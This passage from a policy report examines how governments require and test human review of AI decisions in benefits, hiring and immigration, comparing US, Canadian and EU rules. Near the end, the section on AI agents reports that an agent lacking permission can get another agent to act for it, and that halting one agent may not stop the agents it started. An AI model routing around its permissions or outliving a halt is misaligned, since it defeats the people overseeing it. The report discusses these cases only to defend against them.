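Public approval doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city dropped it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human decisions, after which it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Voters might also make the opposite mistake and approve a harsh fraud detector aimed at an unpopular group. Still, publishing the evidence gives opponents something specific to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First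 in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises American states to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how.

### Letting a system decide alone, or banning it

The best argument for letting a system decide alone is that requiring a human decision-maker can harm the people the requirement is meant to protect. Suppose the law pays a fixed benefit for every registered child, and live tests show that a system gets 50 claims in 100,000 wrong while caseworkers get 500 wrong. Requiring a caseworker would add 450 mistakes per 100,000 claims and delay payments to many families. It would also occupy staff who could be helping people with complicated claims.

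Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that avoids flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq leaves much of the detail open, including what privacy and equality require, so the protection people get would depend on the quality of the tests behind the right.

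This approach fits decisions with a fixed rule, reliable records, a right answer that testers can establish, and mistakes that are easy to reverse. Confirming pension age and renewing a parking permit are examples. The agency would still need staff people could contact about a wrong record, as Taylor needed someone to look into hers.

The best argument for a ban is that some systems become more dangerous as they improve. Face recognition that never made a mistake would let police identify everyone at a demonstration, and a careful reviewer would only confirm the names. Green wants outright bans on such uses, including police face recognition and predictive policing, and several American jurisdictions have passed bans or moratoriums. But the same software might find a missing child, and a ban would prevent that. Lawmakers could instead prohibit scanning crowds but allow narrow searches.

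There is also a good case for keeping AI out of decisions that nobody can test properly. Huq accepts that machines shouldn't decide when the data are inadequate or there is no sound measure of what the machine is supposed to predict. Refusing asylum is a strong candidate because it often depends on whether an official believes someone's account, the government rarely learns what happened to the people it sent back, and a mistake may be fatal. An agency can't show that a system is good at deciding which claims to refuse, though it could still test a tool that helps officials find the right country report.

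## How the requirements are written into rules

A law or government-wide policy usually determines whether an agency must test an AI system live or have a human make the decision. Most of these laws and policies require testing and human oversight in similar words, so an agency's duties depend on the details: which systems the rule covers, what the agency must test, what the person must be able to do, who must sign off, who can waive a requirement, and what happens after a breach.

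The US memorandum M-25-21 is a good case to study because its main deadline passed in April 2026 and agencies have had to publish records of what they did.

### The "principal basis" test

Vought applies the strictest rules to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Some uses count as high-impact unless the agency finds otherwise. For benefits, these include deciding claims, checking whether people still qualify, detecting fraud and setting penalties. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing.

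A decision can have more than one principal basis, so a fraud score can count as one even if the caseworker who stops a payment also relied on a suspicious bank statement. Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer doesn't automatically take a system out of the category. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a process on the list without being high-impact if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Many agencies have relied on this argument.

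The memorandum doesn't cover software that follows only human-written rules. Robodebt would therefore have escaped it entirely, and so would Australia's aged care algorithm.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human-resources agency, explained in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) how it would apply the test to hiring. According to OPM, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's review justifies the decision. If officials in practice just approve the output, it remains a principal basis and the safeguards apply. OPM applies this reasoning even to tools that rank candidates or propose rejecting them.

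OPM is right that reviewing a case differs from just signing it. But an agency can't tell which its officials are doing without a test, and once it concludes that they review independently, it no longer has to run the tests required for high-impact AI. One of OPM's conditions is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. To check this, an agency would have to give some officials the documents without the AI's output and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. OPM asks for sampling to establish that résumé-screening tools are accurate, but doesn't ask for this comparison.

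Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raises a related problem in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). A tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations about them will probably strongly affect who gets the job, but the agency may not have to apply any of the minimum safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

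Friedler's test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover a tool that only sorts a file's documents by date. An agency shouldn't need a full impact assessment for that. A workable version would cover every tool in the process and require more testing where a mistake could do more harm.

### The seven practices and their 2024 version

M-25-21 requires agencies to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. Most come from M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, but M-25-21 shortened several. The last column lists requirements from M-24-10 that M-25-21 dropped or weakened, some of which applied only to AI that affected people's rights.

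| Practice | M-25-21 (2025) | Dropped or weakened from M-24-10 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Tests and plans that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" | Test conditions as close as possible to real use |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits compared with the existing process, data, effects on rights, costs | Ways the AI could fail because of the people using it |
| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, where feasible | A review at least once a year, with new real-world tests |
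| Training | Operators can interpret the output and act on it | Training that deals with automation bias |
| Human oversight | Oversight "suitable" for the use | Identifying decisions the AI may not make without further oversight |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Notice of an adverse decision, and a way to opt out where practicable |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Consultation with the communities affected |

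The change to testing matters most for live trials. Under M-24-10, agencies had to make sure that AI would work in its intended real-world context, and test conditions were to "mirror as closely as possible the conditions in which the AI will be deployed". M-25-21 refers to outcomes instead of conditions. An agency could argue that a back-test is enough, because past cases have real outcomes. Amsterdam's early tests of Smart Check might well have passed on that reading. Vought mentions testing in real-world conditions only when encouraging agencies to do it, where practicable, for AI they buy.

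An agency that can't see a supplier's code or model may test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Both methods can reveal errors in the output, but they don't involve a caseworker. The second also gives the supplier a chance to train the model on the test cases, a risk that Vought warns about elsewhere in the memorandum.

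The independent reviewer of the impact assessment sends any comments to the official who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can point out that nobody tested the system on incoming claims, but has no power under the memorandum to stop the launch. Vought encourages agencies to give the signing role to whoever is accountable for the programme's results. This makes clear who made the decision, which is valuable if something goes wrong, but the same person may be under pressure to cut costs or clear a backlog.

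A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice only after finding that following it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer can't delegate this power. Deciding that a system isn't high-impact requires much less. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make that decision for a listed use, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another "appropriate" official can also make the decision, and has to document it but doesn't have to assess the risks. An agency that wants to avoid a practice will usually find it easier to reclassify the system than to ask for a waiver.

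If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it alone to get a court to shut down a non-compliant system. Enforcement depends on the budget office and the agencies themselves.

### What agencies had documented by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and some didn't reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or stopped every use that didn't comply.

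Other agencies had gaps. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's published inventory of AI uses showed that the independent review was unfinished and monitoring was still being developed. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

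The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records-management system as no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These changes may be correct, since software that helps staff write emails probably isn't a principal basis for any decision. But the agency no longer has to apply the minimum practices to a reclassified tool, so outsiders have less evidence for judging whether the change was wrong.

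FedScoop found one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, and tools classified that way need no waiver. So the near absence of waivers doesn't show that agencies were meeting the requirements.

The government-wide figures raise the same doubt. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 12 per cent were high-impact. In 2024, about 16 per cent were in the equivalent categories. The number of covered uses still rose, from roughly 340 to 430, because the total grew so much. NASA also distorts the comparison. Its reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 was high-impact.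 Without NASA, the 2025 share is between 13 and 14 per cent.

Another 110 uses were on the presumed list, but agencies had decided they were not high-impact. Including them raises the share to 15 per cent. Some of the 110 might not have been covered by the 2024 rules either, so the new test may not explain the whole difference.

The share of listed AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between departments. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that it was 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs, 36 per cent at Justice and 23 per cent at Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services listed just two high-impact uses among nearly 450. These departments do different work, but one would expect a health department to have more than two, because the definition includes effects on human health.

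### Homeland Security's records and its new waiver

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The inventory lists over 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several puzzling changes. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a tool for checking travellers' identities as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices don't fully apply, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also revealed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been in service since June 2025, though the previous inventory had listed it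 as not yet deployed.

Other changes were more encouraging. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one screening tool as high-impact and added information about its safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. DHS didn't respond to FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear whether the memorandum contributed to this.

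*DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The duty to stop non-compliant systems seems unlikely to work in these conditions. If an agency leaves its records blank from April to July, nobody outside can tell whether it was using the systems safely, without safeguards, or not at all.

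In September 2026, DHS loosened its own policy by letting its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. One of these bans prevents DHS from relying solely on AI to arrest someone or deny a government benefit. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the new power alarmed experts. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

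An officer who uses the new waiver power must record the technical and operational reasons and can't override the law or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies to high-impact AI. The officer can waive only the extra protection that DHS had added for itself. DHS also narrowed its requirement for human oversight to high-impact AI. The previous version covered any AI used for significant or final decisions, as well as AI that affected rights or safety. Whether DHS requires a person to oversee a system now depends on the disputed "principal basis" test.

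### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government decides how much protection a system needs by scoring it. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. It also covers software that follows hand-written rules, so it would have applied to a system like Robodebt.

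The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and Level IV for those with very serious and irreversible effects. In the directive's 2024 text, the main requirements rise with the level:

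| Level | Review by experts | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Can be the system | No special approval |
| II | At least one expert | Can be the system | No special approval |
| III | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This has clear advantages over the American test. The department can't avoid the rule by saying that an official reviews the output, and it has to publish the expert review or a summary of it. A low-risk system can also make decisions without a person, which is consistent with the argument for keeping people out of simple calculations.

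However, the scoring gives departments credit for safeguards that may never have caught an error. A department that gets at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk can deduct 15 per cent from the system's risk score. Level III begins just above 50 per cent, so a system that scores 58 would drop to about 49 and move to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Good safeguards are a sensible reason to worry less about a system, but the department earns these points by answering questions about its own plans.

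The directive's testing requirements also focus on the system. Departments must check the data for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. They don't have to show that the official who makes the final decision at Level III or IV decides well. The Secretariat has since carried out a fourth review of the directive and planned to publish the revised text in late spring 2025.

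### The EU's duties on suppliers and agencies

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before launch against measures chosen in advance. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A benefits agency that buys such a system is the deployer, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties go beyond the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that, after the July 2026 amendments, this rule requires organisations only to support staff training, not to achieve a particular result.

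Public bodies must do more than most private companies. Before using a listed high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, describe how people will oversee it, and plan what to do if something goes wrong. They must also register their use of it.

The Act's requirements apply more broadly than the American ones. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, refuse or reclaim essential benefits. The Act exempts tools that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. An agency that scores people for fraud risk therefore can't avoid the requirements by arguing that its caseworkers form their own view.

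The main difficulty is that most of these requirements don't apply until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers set fixed dates, so agencies shouldn't expect further delay if the technical standards are late. Bans on a few practices, including exploiting vulnerable people, have applied since February 2025. National regulators received their enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice enforcement can't begin in a country until it has set up its authority.

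The EU system relies less on self-policing than the American or Canadian one, because a regulator will eventually be able to act against an agency that breaks the rules. But each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

### Australia and the American states

Australia's government-wide AI policy, whose second version took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name accountable officials, publish a statement about their use of AI, and assess the impact of certain uses. The policy is of limited help with the problems Australia has had, because Robodebt and the aged care algorithm both used fixed rules. The Robodebt royal commission's recommendations covered automated decisions of every kind, but the health department has not carried out all of them.

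American states need their own rules because M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, while states run many benefits programmes. Montana passed a law in 2025 that requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations by state and local government, though the reviewer may not have time to read the file. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure doesn't give them a human decision. The Texas law also forbids the government to use AI for social scoring, which rates people on their general behaviour.

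### One benefits tool under three sets of rules

Suppose an agency buys a machine-learning tool that scores each current claim for the risk of overpayment and recommends suspending payment if the score is above 80. A caseworker has eight minutes to read the file and accept or reject the recommendation. The tool did well in the supplier's back-test, but nobody has tested it with caseworkers.

| | US: M-25-21 | Canada: the directive | EU: the AI Act |
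|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool covered? | Presumably, unless the agency finds that the score is not a principal basis for suspensions | Yes | Yes, because it profiles people |
| Testing before launch | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Check for bias in the data, plus expert review | Supplier tests against measures set in advance |
| Human role | "Suitable" oversight | Final decision at Level III, none required at Level II | Trained overseers with authority to override |
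| Who signs | The official who accepts the risk | The department's head at Level III | Supplier declares compliance, agency assesses effects on rights |
| Who can waive a duty | The agency's Chief AI Officer | Not the department itself | Not the agency itself |
| After a breach | Agency must stop using the tool | Internal government measures | Regulator can act, and fines depend on national law |

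The American agency can avoid the requirements most easily. It can write to its Chief AI Officer that caseworkers read the evidence and make their own decisions. If the officer accepts this, none of the seven practices applies. By OPM's reasoning, the claim would be wrong if the caseworkers were just accepting the AI's recommendations. But OPM's guidance is about hiring, and the agency hasn't collected any evidence on whether its caseworkers do this.

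In Canada, the requirement for a human decision-maker depends on the questionnaire score. At Level III, a caseworker must make the final decision. If the department's promised safeguards lower the score to Level II, the department could let the tool suspend payments by itself. In the EU, the launch date matters most. If the agency launches the tool in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply. If it launches in January 2028, the duties apply from the first day.

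All three agencies could comply without finding out how many wrong suspensions their caseworkers catch in eight minutes. Claimants would learn more from that number about how well they are protected than from anything else in the table.

### The gap between testing the system and providing a person

Green's survey of oversight policies found that governments consistently required people to oversee algorithms without requiring evidence that those people could do it well. The rules reviewed here are better worded, but none of them solves this problem.

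Among the government-wide rules, M-24-10 came closest to requiring agencies to test their human reviewers. Agencies had to consider how the AI might fail because of its human users, train staff to deal with automation bias, and make sure that the human part of the system managed risks effectively. The memorandum didn't prescribe a test, but an agency could hardly have shown that the human part was effective without testing its reviewers. M-25-21 omits all three requirements. It still requires "assessment" of the people who operate high-impact AI, but an agency could use that word to justify either planting known errors in their work or giving them a multiple-choice quiz.

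The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the supplier and the agency, but gives neither a clear duty to measure the final decisions. The supplier tests the system, possibly before any of the agency's caseworkers have used it. The agency then chooses trained people to oversee it. Article 14 requires a design that helps these people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors.

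OPM's guidance fills part of the gap. Its model form for declaring that a tool isn't high-impact commits the agency to reconsider that declaration if tests or audits show that the review controls aren't working as documented. Poor human review could therefore make the tool subject to the full safeguards. But the form is optional, and the guidance covers only hiring. It also sets no deadline for the audit, so an agency that never checks its reviewers won't find a reason to reconsider.

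Agencies may also need more help with the audits. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the White House's AI guidance doesn't clearly explain how to evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). Most benefits files contain such information.

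A short addition would make any of these rules much more effective. It would require the agency to report, before launch and every year afterwards, how well the tool and its reviewers perform together and how many wrong and right outputs the reviewers overturned. The duty could be limited to decisions such as stopping a payment or refusing a claim, since it would be excessive for a tool that only sorts mail. Staff would have to decide some cases twice, but unless an agency checks whether its reviewers catch errors, it has little basis for calling them a safeguard.

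## Running human review in a working agency

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees trucking safety in the United States, handles about 500,000 inspections a year. If an AI system did part of the work and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each result, the reviews would take some 83,000 hours a year, or about 50 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes is an assumption; at two minutes the agency would need ten reviewers, and at thirty, 150. Until an agency decides how long a review should take, nobody can tell the cost or value of the human review it promises.

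### Officials who would take people out of the loop

The inspection figure comes from Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, who argued in May 2026 that some uses of AI will have to run without a person in the loop. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," Saini said in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. Saini wants AI agents to request documents from trucking companies and take over other low-risk tasks. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a similar view from Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture. Rojas said in October that the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop, but would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and good risk management.

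Other officials in the same reports disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation." Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the work there was too complex for AI to replace people. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, also wants people in the loop, and said someone who gives a child a gun is still responsible for the consequences.

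The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Swygert was talking about replacing staff altogether, while Saini wants to hand over "benign decisions". Rojas spoke mostly about networks and IT tools, so those remarks are little help in judging whether a person should review a refused benefit. None of the officials gave figures on how many errors reviewers catch.

Agencies are short of staff. FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts* reported a net loss of nearly 265,000 federal workers between January 2025 and March 2026. But monitoring an AI system also takes skilled staff. According to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026), the Government Accountability Office warned that cuts had left the tax agency with fewer people able to develop and support AI tools. An agency that stops reviewing cases because of staff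 cuts may also have nobody to notice when the system goes wrong.

### Which cases a person should see

Most agencies can't review every decision, so they have to choose which ones to check. One rule is to review every decision that goes against someone. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on ranking households for humanitarian aid, adopts a strict version in which the system may queue households for human review but may not reject anyone. Reviewing these decisions puts staff time where a mistake hurts most, but reviewers never see the wrong approvals. And if the aid runs out before officials reach the end of the queue, the ranking has in effect rejected the households still waiting.

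A second rule is to review by stakes, so that serious or irreversible decisions wait for a person and the rest go ahead. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) tried this on 11 appeals over insurers' refusals to cover treatment. The system held six for a person, several of them because of possible neurological harm. It treated the other five as clear and put them in a queue from which people would check 10 per cent. It upheld the refusal in two of those five, and if either decision was wrong, there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody would check it. Eleven appeals are far too few to show that the sorting was reliable. For a benefits agency, the hard part is deciding what counts as serious, because a £40 error may be trivial for one claimant and leave another without food.

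An agency can also send reviewers the outputs with the lowest confidence scores. Yorke tested how this might work with the language model that sorted parliamentary questions by topic. The confidence score was the probability the model gave to a topic code, and every output below 0.99 was flagged. With the default settings, this rule flagged 36.0 per cent of the outputs, including about two-thirds of the labels that differed from the human coders'. The other third scored 0.99 or higher, so no reviewer would have seen them.

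The share of outputs flagged varied with the settings, from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent across the eight set-ups. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of outputs and caught fewer than 2 per cent of the errors. An agency with 100,000 outputs a year and ten minutes for each review would spend 150 hours a year on review at the lowest rate and more than 6,800 at the highest. A technician could therefore remove most of the human review by changing a prompt, even if no one had decided to reduce it.

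The method of extracting scores may explain much of the drop in Yorke's result, because when the model reasoned first, the score may have come from a point in the text before its final answer. The study also observed no reviewers, and sorting questions by topic is a different task from deciding claims. The result still gives agencies a good reason to check what share of errors their own rule catches, which they can do on closed cases.

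Random samples are a poor way to find individual mistakes. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest estimated bias identified 55 per cent of the applicants harmed by bias, while reviewing a random 5 per cent identified 6 per cent. But the targeted method detects only bias and would miss other errors, such as a lost payslip, so the agency still needs to review a random sample to find what its targeted reviews miss.

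For the most serious cases, an agency can have a second person decide independently and a third settle any disagreement. This at least doubles the cost, and it doesn't catch mistakes that the first two people both make. Using software for the second decision is cheaper but may be less independent. Yorke found 191 questions, about 16 per cent of the total, on which all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. An agency that reviewed only disagreements between versions of one model would never look at cases like these.

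A sensible mixture for many agencies would be to review all refusals, the least certain approvals and a small random sample of everything else.

### Setting up the review

The first practical question is how many minutes a case needs. Reviewers with too little time can miss serious defects, as has happened at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Its staff check as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which courts grant to debt collectors when the person they are suing doesn't respond. They spend about four minutes on each request, although a file averages 55 pages and has to meet more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students who checked such files carefully took 14.1 minutes on average. In the study's random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should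 have prevented judgment, but the court had granted all six. Giving every file the extra ten minutes would take about 5,000 hours a year, or three full-time staff.

Worledge and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed files with a checklist and a ten-minute limit. Half of them had an AI tool that made recommendations and quoted the relevant passages. Students without the tool caught 8 of 11 serious defects but also rejected 18 per cent of the sound files. Those with it caught 9 of 11, rejected 9 per cent of the sound files and worked about a quarter faster. They caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations but accepted some that they might have caught alone. The tool seems to have helped, but the gap between the court and the students without AI was bigger. The students' extra time, their checklist and their greater readiness to reject a file may explain much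 of that gap.

Once an agency knows how long a review takes, it can cap each reviewer's load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking how long cases wait, how many approvals a reviewer makes per hour and how long each one takes. If the load goes over the cap, the agency should slow the system down or add reviewers. Managers will be tempted to raise the cap instead, so someone outside the team should have to approve any increase.

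Reviewers need the authority to override a result. The official who can halt the whole system has to be available whenever it is running and free to act without a committee's permission. If an agency has replaced 60 caseworkers with six reviewers, that official may keep a faulty system running because halting it would leave claimants unpaid. The agency therefore needs a plan for handling the work in the first weeks without the system, such as paying existing claimants at their last correct rate while staff decide urgent new claims by hand.

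The agency then has to test the reviewers by planting known errors in their ordinary work and checking how many they catch. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what people catch in normal working conditions with what they catch when they have enough time and resources. If reviewers find 70 per cent of planted errors with unlimited time but 30 per cent in normal conditions, the workload is the main problem. If they find 30 per cent either way, more time won't help, and the agency should look at their training or the information on their screens.

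### Watching the system in use

A log of overrides should record the system's output, the final decision, the reason, the time spent and, where the law allows, the claimant's group. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claims from citizens and 1,000 from non-citizens, and reviewers clear 120 of the first group and 60 of the second. The system may make more mistakes about citizens, or reviewers may give citizens the benefit of the doubt. To find out, the agency can have experts review 200 claims from each group whose flags were confirmed, without knowing the claimant's group.

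Alarms can reveal changes in the incoming data before anyone complains. Suppose a system normally flags 8 per cent of 2,000 claims a week, or 160. Chance will rarely move that number by more than 36, so the agency could set alarms at 124 and 196 and expect a false alarm about once in seven years. With 20 such alarms, including ones for blank fields or late payroll records, it would get a false one about every four months, which staff can manage. Someone still has to investigate each alarm, since a jump in flags could come from a broken data feed or from a factory closing. The alarms detect only changes, so they will miss a system that was wrong from the first day.

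The agency also has to retest when the supplier updates the model. Even an unchanged model's labels can vary between runs. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times with the same settings, pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.8 per cent of labels. The agency should therefore measure how much the old version's labels vary between runs before it attributes differences to the update.

The useful test that takes the least work is to run both versions on the same closed claims. If they differ on 100 of 2,000, two experts who each spend 20 minutes on every disputed claim can find out which version is better in about 67 hours of combined work. They should also check some of the other 1,900. The agency must also decide what standard the new version has to meet. Yorke notes that one UK testing framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs judged acceptable.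 That might be enough for a tool that suggests report headings, but a benefits agency's system could pass with almost one output in five unacceptable.

None of this is possible if the contract forbids testing or lets the supplier change the model without notice. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to include contract terms that allow regular tests, for example every three or six months. Agencies must choose the data for their independent tests. These data should be as similar as possible to those in live use, and the supplier should not have access to them. This is closer to a rule on live testing than anything M-25-21 requires, although it covers only the data, not the reviewers.

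The memorandum is weaker on updates. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before launch, or that the supplier restore the old version if it fails. A clause that the government's central purchasing agency proposed in 2026 would go further. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, contractors would have to give 30 days' written notice before material changes such as replacing a language model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the clause would exempt language models embedded in common commercial products and let contractors keep their source code and model weights secret.

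The secrecy matters little for these tests, because an agency can compare two versions by their outputs. Thirty days is long enough to compare them on 2,000 claims but too short to learn how reviewers respond to the new version, since a test with planted errors may take months. An agency therefore needs both notice before the launch and the right to go back to the old version after it.

Successful appeals are another source of evidence, which an agency wastes if it corrects only the claim that was appealed. Suppose three people win appeals in a month because the software read their weekly wages as monthly. If staff search for everyone else with weekly payslips and find 140 people, they can correct those claims without waiting for appeals. The agency can also use the three original mistakes to test its reviewers and the supplier's next version of the software.

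### Keeping reviewers able to disagree

Reviewers can come to rely more on the system over time, as people did in Spatola's experiments. They can also forget how to decide a case without it, and new recruits may never learn. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting aside a share of decisions for people to make.

If an agency with 100,000 claims a year set aside 3 per cent for staff to decide without the system, and each claim took an hour, the work would take 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time staff. Besides giving staff practice, these claims would show how accurate people are without the system and provide training data that it has not influenced. The agency should choose the claims at random, or staff may get only the unusual ones. Reid and colleagues don't give a figure for this share, so 3 per cent is a guess that the agency would have to check by testing reviewers again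 each year.

Boredom is a problem too. The experts in Faas and colleagues' small workshops wanted a clear role, some understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contact with other reviewers, and a sense that they were contributing something. An agency could have reviewers meet each week to discuss disputed claims, and tell them which of their overrides led to a fix in the software. Both steps are cheap, but whether they help reviewers catch more errors is untested.

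### Agents that take many small actions

An AI agent is harder to review because it takes many steps before it reaches a result. In a survey reported by ExecutiveGov and sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, 15 per cent of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented AI agents, and 53 per cent said theirs were exploring or piloting them.

Suppose an agent takes 12 actions on each of 100,000 claims, such as opening records, requesting payslips and updating a file. An agency could give it very limited permissions and have a person approve every action. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of six full-time staff. This approach would probably also work badly. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval tire people until they approve by reflex.

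With the same 10,000 hours, reviewers could spend three minutes on each of the two most consequential actions, such as sending a warning letter and changing a payment. This seems a much better use of their time, but it lets early mistakes through. If the agent misreads a payslip at the third step, the reviewer at the eleventh step may see only a well-written letter based on the wrong income. The reviewer needs a short record of what the agent did and which documents it used, with links to the originals.

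A third approach is to let the agent act freely as long as its actions are reversible. It might write changes to a copy of the file or hold letters for a day before they go out. This requires very little staff time, but somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can reverse it. Some actions also can't be reversed for the claimant. Even a request for documents, which Saini sees as low-risk, can do serious harm if people lose money when they fail to reply, as happened under Robodebt.

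The approaches work best together. An agency could let the agent take reversible steps alone, require approval for anything that affects a claimant's money or sets a deadline, and withhold the permissions for everything else. But limited permissions can fail when agents work together. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask another agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Software should therefore check the authority for each privileged action when it happens. Stopping one agent also may not stop the others it started, so the halt button has to stop them all.

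### One benefits system from shadow run to full use

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 housing benefit claims a year and buys a system that recommends paying or refusing each one. The agency plans to pay recommended approvals automatically and have a person review every recommended refusal. All figures here are invented.

The agency starts with an eight-week shadow run on about 15,000 claims. Based on the back-test, it expected the system to recommend refusing 15 per cent of claims, but in the first fortnight the system recommends refusing 24 per cent. This is because payroll records are arriving two days late, and the software treats a missing record as a failure to provide evidence. The supplier fixes the problem, and the agency moves on only after the rate has stayed near 15 per cent for four weeks.

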